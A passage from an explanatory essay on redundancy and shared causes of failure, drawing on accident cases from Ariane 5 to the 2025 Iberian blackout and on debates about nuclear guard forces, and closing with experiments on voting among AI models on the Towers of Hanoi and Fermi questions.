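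Engineers had looked for errors of this kind and found seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected four and left the other three unprotected because they believed that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They also wanted to limit the processor's workload. For horizontal speed, their belief was correct for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, and they used software models instead of the real units in simulations of the whole flight. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

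Separately written software might not have helped. A second team might by chance have protected the conversion, but if it had worked from the same specification, it would also have had no Ariane 5 trajectory to check against, and its software would also have stopped the processor after any error. As in the early N-version experiments, the most dangerous mistakes were in the specification, which both teams would have shared.

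Within a week, the European Space Agency ordered specialized audits and strengthened its qualification review, according to its *Measures taken after 1st Ariane-5 test flight* (1996). The board later made 14 recommendations, including switching off the alignment routine at liftoff, having sensors keep sending their best available data, and running complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible.

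### Shared location: United Airlines Flight 232

On July 19, 1989, the fan disk of a DC-10's tail engine burst at cruising altitude. The pilots of a DC-10 can move its control surfaces only with hydraulic pressure, so the designers gave it three separate hydraulic systems, but all three had pipes in the tail. One system lost its fluid when the burst tore away parts of the engine that drove its pumps, and fragments cut the pipes of the other two.

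The crew could still steer a little by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft crashed on landing. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (1990), counted 111 deaths among the 296 people on board.

The DC-10's three hydraulic systems had separate pumps and fluid, which protected the aircraft against a worn pump or a leaking pipe in one system, but not against debris that swept through a space containing all three. The designers would have needed shielding, a way to stop the fluid from draining out, or more distance between the systems, as Airbus leaves between its flight-control cables.

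The disk burst because a fatigue crack had grown from a defect in the metal, and the NTSB faulted United's inspections for missing it. James Albright, a pilot, argues in *Case Study United Airlines 232* that the NTSB got the cause wrong. In his view, an engine failure should never have led to the loss of all three hydraulic systems, so the real cause was the FAA's approach to certifying aircraft. The NTSB's finding of probable cause, quoted in the encyclopedia article *United Airlines Flight 232*, does include that the debris "exceeded the level of protection" designed into the hydraulic systems. But Albright's emphasis is more useful to a designer. Better inspection makes a burst disk less likely, but inspectors will miss some cracks, and the layout of the pipes then determines whether the pilots keep control.

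The manufacturer later added a valve to one of the three hydraulic systems, and the FAA made it mandatory. If the fluid runs low, the valve closes and keeps what is left in the forward part of the system, so the crew still has limited control if damage to the tail drains the rest.

### Shared maintenance: Eastern Air Lines Flight 855

On May 5, 1983, a three-engine Lockheed L-1011 took off from Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. At 9:15, according to the NTSB's *Eastern Airlines Inc. Lockheed L-1011, N334EA*, a light warned of low oil pressure in engine 2. The crew shut that engine down and turned back. Warnings for engines 1 and 3 followed. Engine 3 stopped at 9:28 and engine 1 at 9:33, while the crew was trying to restart engine 2. The aircraft glided down to about 4,000 feet before engine 2 started again, then landed safely in Miami on that engine alone.

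During the night, mechanics had replaced a magnetic plug in the oil system of each engine. The plug collects metal particles, which can be an early sign of wear. It needs rubber O-ring seals to keep the oil in. The mechanics usually received plugs with the seals already fitted, but this time the plugs came from a stockroom and had no seals. Nobody noticed, and all three engines lost their oil in flight.

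The crew at first suspected the gauges, because it seemed almost impossible for three engines to lose their oil at once. That would have been true if the engines had failed independently, but all the plugs came from the same stockroom and the mechanics made the same assumption about each. The crew had shut down engine 2 early, probably while it still had some oil, which may be why they were able to restart it.

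According to NTSB (1984), Eastern's engines of this type had lost oil in 12 earlier incidents in less than two years. Eight of these led the crew to shut down an engine, and in three of the eight, the plug had no seals. The NTSB blamed the accident partly on Eastern's management, which had not acted effectively on these incidents, and on FAA inspectors who had not recognized their significance. The cause was a routine that mechanics carried out on all three engines, but each earlier incident had affected only one, so it looked like an ordinary failure that the other two could cover.

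For aircraft that fly long routes far from an airport, US rules now generally bar an airline from doing the same job on several engines during one maintenance visit if a mistake could disable them. If the airline can't avoid this, a different mechanic must work on each engine or a second qualified person must supervise directly. Different mechanics can still repeat a mistake if they take parts from the same shelf, so working on the engines at different times gives better protection. A bad seal on one engine may then be found while the others still have good seals.

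### Shared environment: Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, had six reactors and 13 emergency diesel generators. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. One generator was under maintenance, and the other 12 started as intended. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site and stopped 11 of the 12.

Many of the generators stood in basements, where the water reached them directly. Most also relied on seawater for cooling, supplied by pumps near the shore on ground only four meters above sea level. The tsunami wrecked these pumps, so the generators that needed them could not keep running even if they stayed dry. The flood also reached much of the switchgear, the electrical panels that connect the generators to the equipment they power. Plants keep batteries for when no generator is running, but the flood disabled those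 too at reactors 1 and 2.

Three of the 13 generators were air-cooled, so they didn't need the pumps on the shore. Engineers had added them in the 1990s and placed them above basement level, and all three stayed dry. But two of them, which served reactors 2 and 4, fed their power through switchgear in a basement that flooded. The third, at reactor 6, stood on ground about three meters higher, and its switchgear stayed dry as well.

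A generator, its cooling and its switchgear are in series, so losing any one of them cuts off the backup power. Diversity in the cooling alone therefore did not help reactors 2 and 4. Reactor 6 was the only one where all three kept working. More water-cooled generators in the same basements would have flooded with the rest.

Operators ran a cable from reactor 6 to reactor 5, and by March 20 the fuel in both had cooled to a safe temperature. The cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted. The surviving generator explains only part of the difference, since reactors 5 and 6 had been shut down for months before the earthquake and were producing much less heat.

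Japan set up a new nuclear regulator in 2012, which introduced stricter requirements for flood protection and backup power in 2013. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to obtain portable pumps and generators and to protect them from floods and earthquakes. The industry also keeps more sets in Memphis and Phoenix. A flood at one plant can't reach that equipment, although someone still has to deliver and connect it in time.

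### Shared control: the Iberian blackout

European grid operators follow the (N-1) criterion, which the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary* quotes from the network code. It requires that after any one element fails, such as a line or a power station, the rest of the grid can handle the new situation within safe limits. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that, by the operators' calculations, the Iberian grid met this rule on the morning of April 28, 2025. The grid collapsed at 12:33 that day, and more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power.

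The problem was that voltage rose too high. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. Reactive power can't travel far without large differences in voltage, so each region has to control its own voltage. A long line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded, but can produce it when lightly loaded, which raises the voltage.

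Two sets of oscillations disturbed the grid in the half hour before the Iberian blackout. Operators reconnected lines and reduced exports to France to damp them. According to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, this worked but left the lines more lightly loaded, and voltages rose. The voltages were still within limits at 12:32.

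Wind and solar plants in Spain then reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to the power they produced, whatever the voltage, so they also absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off plants that were producing 355 megawatts. Plants producing another 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts more were lost within the next two seconds. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for those still running.

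In Spain, each failure made the next more likely, whereas in the other four accidents one event reached each duplicate separately. If each plant that disconnects causes an average of 0.5 others to disconnect, the disturbance dies out after about two plants in total. If the average is 1.5, the tenth round alone disconnects about 58 plants. The N-1 calculation covers the loss of one element while the others stay connected, so it may not show which of these situations the grid is in.

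Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes how little margin there was between the grid's permitted voltage and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Spain's 400-kilovolt grid could reach 435 kilovolts for short periods, while the harmonized European range ends at 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service. Some disconnected at lower voltages because their protection was set below the required level. The protection prevented damage to individual plants, but the grid depended on those plants staying connected.

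The backups were too slow or suited to a different problem. Shunt reactors are coils that absorb reactive power. The panel found that only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had to switch on the rest by hand. Bialek reports that ten conventional power stations were controlling the voltage, fewer than usual, and that a replacement for one lost to a fire did not connect in time. The stations absorbed less than 75% of the reactive power that the grid operator requested. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when the frequency drops, then disconnected equipment that was absorbing reactive power, and this pushed the voltage even higher. According to Bialek, blocking the load shedding would not have saved the grid.

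Portugal also had a lot of wind and solar power, but its larger renewable plants help to control the voltage, and none disconnected until the collapse in Spain brought down the Portuguese grid too. This supports Bialek's view that the problem was caused by the way Spain controlled its renewable plants, not by renewable power as such. A shortage of rotating machinery, which steadies the frequency, was not to blame either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that Spain would have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe even with much more such machinery.

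In October 2025, Spain began to authorize renewable plants to control voltage, and it adopted further rules in 2026. The panel's recommendations, which are voluntary, also include automatic switching of shunt reactors, the 420-kilovolt limit, checks on protection settings, and defense plans that respond to fast changes in voltage.

The panel called the Iberian blackout the first of its kind in Europe. Three weeks later, high voltage caused another blackout in North Macedonia. According to ENTSO-E (2026), the country was running its grid above 420 kilovolts on May 18, 2025, when every transformer between its 400- and 110-kilovolt networks disconnected.

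### What accident reports can and cannot show

Accident investigators can often prove how a failure spread, which is a more specific conclusion than a count of past failures can support. Searchers recovered both of Ariane's reference units, and the data in their memories matched the investigators' explanation. When engineers simulated the flight with its actual trajectory, the same failure occurred. The blackout panel used simulations to compare remedies and found that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the collapse.

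The evidence is weaker when an accident involves equipment from many owners. Bialek notes that the panel could not establish why most of the plants disconnected in the last group before the final collapse. Digital Substation adds that there were too few high-resolution instruments to reconstruct the oscillations fully. People with a stake in the findings may also read the same report differently. Red Eléctrica (2026), Spain's grid operator, maintains that the panel's report contains no cause attributable to the company. Bialek reports that a month later the Spanish regulator opened investigations into the company and the large power producers, and their results are not yet known.

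Selection is the greater problem, as it was with the reports of sump pumps shut off by lightning. A backup could take over in 9,990 of 10,000 failures and still have failed in every accident that was reported. Five accidents chosen to illustrate five kinds of shared cause also can't show which kind is the most common. Even assigning an accident to one kind takes judgment, since the Fukushima generators shared low-lying locations as well as a flood.

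Some successes appear in these reports, usually as background. In eight of the incidents before Flight 855, Eastern's crews shut down one engine and relied on the others. Lions writes that in a program the size of Ariane 5, reviewers successfully deal with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures". No report describes those problems in the detail that the board gave to the one reviewers missed.

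## How organizations respond to redundancy and layered defenses

A pump works the same way with or without a second pump beside it, but people may behave differently when they know they have a backup. They may check one another's work and catch mistakes, or they may check less because they expect someone else to do it. Eastern's managers may have tolerated the earlier oil losses because the other engines had always kept the aircraft flying.

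### Five levels in a nuclear plant

*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an IAEA expert advisory group, sets out five levels of defense. Each should take over if the one before it fails.

| Level | Purpose | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high quality in construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and limiting systems, surveillance |
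| 3 | Control accidents that the design allows for | Engineered safety systems, accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Additional measures, accident management |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a large radioactive release | Off-site emergency response |

At level 1, good steel and careful welding make a pipe in a reactor's cooling circuit unlikely to crack. At level 2, inspectors or instruments detect a crack or a small leak before it gets worse. If the pipe breaks anyway, emergency pumps at level 3 keep the fuel covered with water. If those pumps fail, operators at level 4 use whatever other water and equipment they have and try to keep the containment building intact. At level 5, the authorities tell people nearby to take shelter or leave.

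The IAEA's experts put prevention first because a plant becomes less predictable once it departs from normal operation. Engineers originally worked with three levels of defence. They added two more, accident management and off-site response, after studying severe accidents, including the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses all five levels.

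The levels can't always be independent, as the IAEA acknowledges. A fire, flood or earthquake can cause an accident and also disable the means of dealing with it, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. For a few events, such as the sudden rupture of the reactor pressure vessel, there may be no feasible second level. Designers then rely on better materials, more inspection and a wider margin.

Two of the agency's rules address the risk that people will neglect one layer of defense because there are others. Operators are not allowed to keep a plant running without one element of its defenses just because the others are working, and designers cannot use accident management to excuse weaknesses at the earlier levels.

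### Errors that stay hidden

The British psychologist James Reason compared layers of defense to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which stand for weaknesses such as a faulty alarm or a badly written procedure. Usually another slice covers a hole in one, and an accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up.

In the Swiss cheese model, each layer of defense is a slice and its weaknesses are holes. If holes cover a tenth of each of four slices and their positions are unrelated, a straight line through the stack passes through holes in all four one time in 10,000. But the same managers usually pay for all the layers, so cutting maintenance can weaken every layer at once. If the holes in every slice double in area, the line gets through 16 times as often.

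Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, cites Reason's view that most significant human errors are latent, meaning they go unnoticed until something else goes wrong. This is especially true in redundant systems. A driver in Paris notices a mistake at once, but a nuclear engineer who misunderstands a shutdown procedure may not find out until the procedure is needed.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen called this problem the fallacy of defense in depth. People soon notice when their only barrier fails, but when there are several, the loss of one has no visible effect, so errors can accumulate until one more is enough to cause an accident. Suppose a plant has four barriers, each of which breaks down with no visible sign about once in ten years, independently of the others. If nobody tests them, the chance that none of them works after ten years is 16%. With monthly tests and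 immediate repairs, the chance that all four are broken at any moment is less than one in 100 million.

Rasmussen's argument is therefore a strong reason to test backups, but a weaker reason to leave them out. Testing can be difficult when a backup rarely operates. Downer describes a valve in the Boeing 737's rudder controls that had a main slide and a second slide that was used less. In 1995 the FAA objected that the second slide could fail unnoticed, leaving the aircraft one failure away from disaster for long periods.

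### The case for overlap

In a 1969 article, the political scientist Martin Landau argued that redundancy could make public administration reliable, as it does engineered systems. He was challenging the common view that overlap between government offices is waste. If reformers remove all duplication, the offices form a series system, in which one office's mistake can spoil the result. But overlap costs money, and two intelligence agencies that rely on the same informant may both be wrong.

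In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organizations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They identified redundancy as one of these organizations' main strategies and criticized management models that remove it for efficiency. In Downer's account of related research on Navy ships, navigators share knowledge across the team and have light enough workloads to watch and help one another. Unlike a machine's spare parts, they can correct one another's misunderstandings. They also check the ship's satellite position against bearings on landmarks.

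These studies explain how overlap can catch errors, but they are weak evidence of how much safety it adds. The researchers chose organizations with good records, so they could not compare them with similar ones that had less redundancy. Aircraft carriers also train constantly, which may account for some of their success. And overlap doesn't guarantee that people will check each other. In 1972, an Eastern Air Lines crew became so absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light that nobody noticed the autopilot had disengaged, and the aircraft crashed near Miami, killing 101 of the 176 people on board. Because a second pilot isn't enough, airlines now study how pilots should share authority and speak up.

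### Safety devices that add risk

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another quickly. A safety device adds another part, which creates more possible interactions. Perrow thought the Space Shuttle's extensive redundancy made its workings mysterious even to its designers. Garman's later doubts about the Shuttle's backup computer were similar.

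In a well-known example, part of a safety device in the Fermi reactor near Detroit broke off in 1966 and blocked the flow of coolant to some of the fuel, which partly melted. Downer also cites Sagan's finding that false signals from safety devices and backups in the American missile-warning system nearly led to nuclear war.

These cases show that a protective device can cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent, but they do not show that such devices usually do more harm than good. Even Perrow wrote that two aircraft engines are better than one, and four better than two.

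### Sagan's warning about nuclear guards

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire because an added guard may himself be a threat, guards may rely on one another, and operators who feel protected may take more risks.

He explained the first danger with an aircraft engine example, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints. Suppose that 40% of engine failures also disable all the other engines, for instance by starting a fire. By the earlier coverage formula, compared with a single-engine aircraft, a two-engine aircraft would crash about a fifth less often, but a three-engine aircraft would crash about a fifth more often. Boeing used a similar analysis, with much more reliable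 engines, to support its decision to give the 777 two engines instead of three or more.

Adding guards raises the chance that at least one secretly works for the attackers, just as adding engines raises the chance that one catches fire. If each recruit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being such an insider, a force of 50 has about a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a force of 100 almost 10%. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a later American Academy of Arts and Sciences paper by Sagan and Matthew Bunn, discusses Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister whose own bodyguards killed her in 1984. Bunn and Sagan warn that organizations that regard their staff as a loyal elite may assume insiders are a problem only elsewhere.

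The second danger is what Sagan called social shirking. Unlike duplicate machines, guards know that they have colleagues, and each may be less alert because he expects the others to notice an intruder. Psychologists have found a similar bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short economic paper, presents a model in which team members save effort by relying on one another, so a system with more redundancy can be less reliable.

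Sagan's third danger is overcompensation, in which people take more risk because they have added protection. A company that feels better protected might, for example, produce more nuclear energy. He cites research finding that laws requiring childproof caps on aspirin led to more poisonings, because parents stopped putting the bottles away.

His main example is the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber O-rings, so that the second would hold back the hot gas if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried that cold would make the first ring slow to seal. Four senior managers at first supported a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. One later recalled concluding that "the secondary O-ring would seat". The cold stiffened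 both rings, and both failed.

Others explain the decision differently. The official inquiry emphasized pressure to launch on time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually accepted O-ring problems as normal, and that the managers were following the established rules for judging risk. Sagan thought neither account explained why the managers did not insist on more data or wait for warmer weather. All three explanations could be partly right. The testimony supports Sagan's claim that the backup influenced the decision, but it can't show what the managers would have done with only one ring.

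### Bunn's reply

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards are not like independent machine parts, and gave reasons why a larger force might perform worse. Existing guards may have to work longer hours. Companies rushing to recruit may do weaker background checks and provide less training, and they may hold down pay to limit the cost. Interviews with guards suggested that all of this was happening at some American plants after regulators ordered tighter security in response to the 2001 attacks.

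But adding guards can also improve security. Guards at some plants said they would probably run away from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. With more and better-armed colleagues, they might stay and fight. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody does a critical task alone. And a single traitor could decide the outcome if five guards faced three attackers, but probably not if there were 20 guards.

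Bunn's last point applies best to an open battle. An insider who steals material or sabotages equipment may not have to fight anyone, just as Gandhi's assassins didn't have to defeat the rest of her guards. The two-person rule is more useful against such an insider than superior numbers, although it fails if both people are insiders or if one stops paying attention.

Bunn also showed how much Sagan's model of shirking depends on its assumptions. In the model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it falls to zero when there are six guards. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, it never reaches zero. Bunn drew curves for this assumption and two others. The table gives figures calculated from his assumptions, counting the force as successful if at least one guard succeeds.

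| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Improve up to ten guards, then decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |

In the last column, a lone guard at a large site is only 10% effective, but each guard becomes more effective as more are added, up to ten. Depending on the column, ten guards are either useless or almost certain to succeed. Bunn found Sagan's version the least plausible, since experienced operators around the world use large guard forces. But he noted that no public data existed on the strength of these effects, and that the effect of adding guards may differ between sites.

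He also questioned whether effectiveness should be expressed as a single percentage. A force that can defeat three attackers may lose to ten, so regulators specify the size and skills of the attacking group that a plant must be able to defeat. Another objection, which the systems researcher Navid Ghaffarzadegan attributes to George Apostolakis, is that extra guards may not be redundant, because a gate that takes ten guards to hold needs all ten.

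Bunn suggested collecting evidence from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already hold, in which both sides use equipment similar to laser tag. The defenders know when these exercises will take place, so they are a poor test of whether defenders shirk on an ordinary night, but they could show whether larger forces coordinate better or worse. At a Stanford panel transcribed in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn had made them both realize how little good empirical work there was on insider threats.

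### A simulation of the three effects

Ghaffarzadegan's 2007 paper *How a System Backfires* tested Sagan's ideas with a computer model. The model starts with eight guards where ten would be enough. Administrators see that security is too low and keep hiring until the gap closes. Hiring takes about three months, and their view of security lags by about six months. Without any of Sagan's effects, security rises to the desired level.

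Adding the insider threat to the model makes the policy backfire. Managers can properly supervise only ten guards, and attackers find it easier to infiltrate a larger force. Security first improves, then declines as infiltrators help the attackers. Administrators respond by hiring more guards, which makes the problem worse.

Shirking alone wastes effort but doesn't stop security from reaching its target. If the target requires ten fully effective guards, a force of 12 does the work of only 8.4, because shirking makes each guard 70% as effective. A force of about 17 does the work of ten. The administrators eventually hire enough guards, but if there is also an insider threat, the extra hiring gives infiltrators more opportunities.

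Overcompensation alone did not make the policy backfire. When administrators feel secure, they open more risky facilities, which need more guards. But they also use their facilities less when security falls, and this slightly reduced the damage from insiders. Over a longer period, the expansion raised the number of guards until infiltration became a serious problem, even if the attackers were weak at the start. Ghaffarzadegan therefore counted the results as support for two of Sagan's three effects.

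The model shows that Sagan's reasoning is consistent and illustrates how one effect can worsen another, but its results depend on numbers that Ghaffarzadegan chose. For example, the chance of infiltration rises 20-fold when the force grows from 10 guards to 12, and each infiltrator adds ten times the attackers' original strength. With much smaller values, the policy might not backfire. The more useful result is that, even with all three effects present, security reached its target when managers expanded their capacity to supervise as they hired. This suggests that any organization that wants to add people should consider who will check them.

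### Can anyone verify extreme reliability?

John Downer, who studies how regulators assess technology, argues that redundancy also affects what people believe about a system's safety. Tests can't confirm the one-in-a-billion failure rates that regulators expect of critical aircraft systems, but engineers can test each redundant part to a modest level and multiply the results. About 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate of one in 1,000 for a single part with 95% confidence. Multiplying the rates for three such parts gives one in a billion, which would take about three billion trials to support directly.

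Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities depends on a judgment that the layers are independent. Design diversity also requires judgment, because someone has to decide which differences matter. Two backup systems might use wires of different thickness, for example, or one might use no electricity. Physical separation requires similar judgment. American and European regulators reviewed the Boeing 747-400 under an identically worded rule on keeping duplicate wires apart, but the Europeans interpreted it more strictly, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring.

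Downer illustrates a mistaken judgment with the case of a British Airways 747 that flew through volcanic ash in 1982, lost all four engines, and restarted them at a lower altitude. The industry had considered the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. Its calculation did not include volcanic ash because nobody had thought of it.

The device that switches to the backup can also fail, but if designers duplicate it, they need another device to manage the duplicates, and so on. They can end this chain by giving the job to a pilot, but regulators assess pilots separately from the aircraft, so the aircraft's calculated reliability may leave out the pilot's mistakes. Separate engines still depend on the same crew, and in 1989 the crew of a British Midland 737 near Kegworth, England, responded to a failing engine by shutting down the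 good one.

Downer notes that aircraft generally turn out to be about as safe as regulators predict, and he doesn't conclude that redundancy is useless. He attributes the accuracy of the predictions mainly to long experience and to the FAA's practice of keeping new designs close to old ones, not to the calculations. The IAEA also warns that shared causes of failure, software, some human errors and the effects of an organization's culture are hard to express as probabilities.

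Downer's criticism is strongest for new technologies, whose regulators have no such record and must rely more on calculation. It is weaker for equipment like diesel generators, because analysts estimate their shared failures from service records. Downer also warns that if regulators require a calculated reliability that only redundancy can provide, manufacturers may add a duplicate even where a simpler system would be safer.

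## Experiments on voting among AI models

Running an AI model again costs much less than adding a second engine or another guard, so developers often ask one model the same question several times, or ask several models, and take the most common answer. How much this helps depends on how often a single run is right and whether the runs make the same mistakes.

### How reliable a single run is

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. A model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which it succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

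A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. Suppose a model fails at a constant rate per hour of work, which is only a rough approximation. A 50% horizon of 16 hours then corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. The same model would fail about 4% of one-hour tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that METR's 80% horizon doubles about every 4.2 months. But under the constant-rate assumption, doubling the horizon only halves the failure rate on a task of fixed length. Reducing the failure rate on one-hour tasks from 4% to one in a million would take about 15 doublings, or more than five years at that pace. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) cites research that found only modest gains in reliability from rapid gains in capability.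 Voting among models might improve reliability faster.

### A million moves without an error

Voting among AI models has had its most striking success so far on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, language models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more. A model that makes an average of one error per 1,000 moves has a 94% chance of solving the puzzle with six disks and practically no chance with 20.

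Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle by calling a language model separately for each move. The prompt contains a general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, both of which go into the next prompt. MAKER repeats each call until one answer has three more votes than any other. It discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), because in early trials such answers often came from confused reasoning. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, MAKER completed the 20-disk puzzle without error.

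Let p be the probability that one answer is right, and k the lead an answer needs to win. In the worst case, all the wrong answers are the same. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The reason is that swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence that ends with the right answer k ahead gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The new sequence has k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones, so it is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely. This ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, so adding them up shows that the wrong answer is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely to win as the right one.

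If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, the right answer wins the vote with a probability of 0.999 when k = 3. If the model is right only 40% of the time, that probability is 0.23, so voting makes a wrong answer more likely than a single attempt would. Requiring a bigger lead lowers the probability further, to 0.02 when k = 10. Meyerson and colleagues state the formula only for p above 0.5, the same threshold as for voting among three machines. Below that, the right answer can still be the likely winner if the wrong votes are split among several alternatives.

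The table shows the formula's results for a model that makes one error per 1,000 moves, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues found for short answers.

| Lead required | Errors per move, about | Chance of completing 20 disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each vote added to the required lead makes an error 1,000 times less likely, so a puzzle 1,000 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. Because every step needs that many votes, the total number of votes grows as s ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps. MAKER counts the votes with ordinary code, so it also avoids the limit that faulty vote counting placed on von Neumann's machines.

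The number of votes needed still depends heavily on p. For a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, a model that is right 99.9% of the time needs about three votes per move, while a model that is right 90% of the time needs about 10, and one that is right 60% of the time needs about 210. The method also relies on small steps. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves at once, two calls would rarely produce the same sequence, and by the paper's formulas the puzzle would cost more than 10,000 times as much to solve.

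The formula assumes that errors are independent and that every move is equally difficult, which was nearly true. When the model was run twice on 10,000 randomly chosen positions, it never failed twice on the same one. In the full puzzle, however, some moves had much higher error rates than others, for no apparent reason. On one, which took 18 votes to settle, the model kept misreading the list of disks on a peg, taking the bottom disk for the top one, and so made an illegal move. The wrong answers agreed on the move but recorded the resulting position in two different ways. Since the vote covered both the move and the position, this split the wrong votes between two candidates, which may have helped the right answer win.

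A single difficult step can therefore ruin a long task. If the model is right only 40% of the time on one move, and its wrong answers all agree, the chance of solving the whole puzzle is at most 0.23, however reliable the other million moves are. Discarding suspicious answers made little difference to the average error rate, but it helped with this problem by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

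Meyerson and colleagues chose a task that suited the method. They supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. They also knew the correct move at every step, so they could measure p before choosing k and check the result afterward. They acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. The experiment is strong evidence that voting can remove scattered errors from a very long task, but it provides much less evidence about tasks in which the model has to work out what to do.

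### Thirty copies of one model

Voting removes errors that vary from run to run, but not those that a model makes every time. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured the two kinds separately in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. Fifteen models, in teams of up to 30 copies, answered 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee was drunk at a conference. The researchers averaged each team's answers on a logarithmic scale.

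If errors are measured in powers of ten, the expected squared error of a team of N copies is

μ² + A + B/N

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions. A is the variance of its average error from question to question, and B is the variance among its answers to the same question. Adding copies shrinks only the last term. In the typical model, A made up about 91% of A + B. Writing ρ for this share, a team of N copies is worth

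N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.906, thirty copies are worth 1.1.

Teams of thirty copies reduced error by a median of 1.7%, and by at most 5.4%, compared with a single copy. If the copies' answers had scattered evenly around the truth on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. The copies behaved as independent draws on any given question, but their answers varied around the same wrong value, much as in Eckhardt and Lee's example of the two coins.

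Making the copies' answers more varied didn't help much either. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, roughly quadrupled the spread of the answers but changed the team's error by only about 1%. The researchers also let the copies read one another's answers and revise their own. After two rounds, disagreement within teams of five had fallen by 93% but their shared error had hardly changed, so an operator who took the growing agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled. Copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much.

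This explains why voting worked so well on the Towers of Hanoi, where most errors were slips that would not recur in another run. On Fermi questions, most errors occurred because the model consistently misjudged a quantity. On a small set of questions about how many objects fit in a container, where answers varied more from run to run, using thirty copies of one model reduced its error by 22%. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested only fairly small models, with extended reasoning switched off, so the balance between the two kinds of error may differ in the strongest models.

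### Different models, same mistakes

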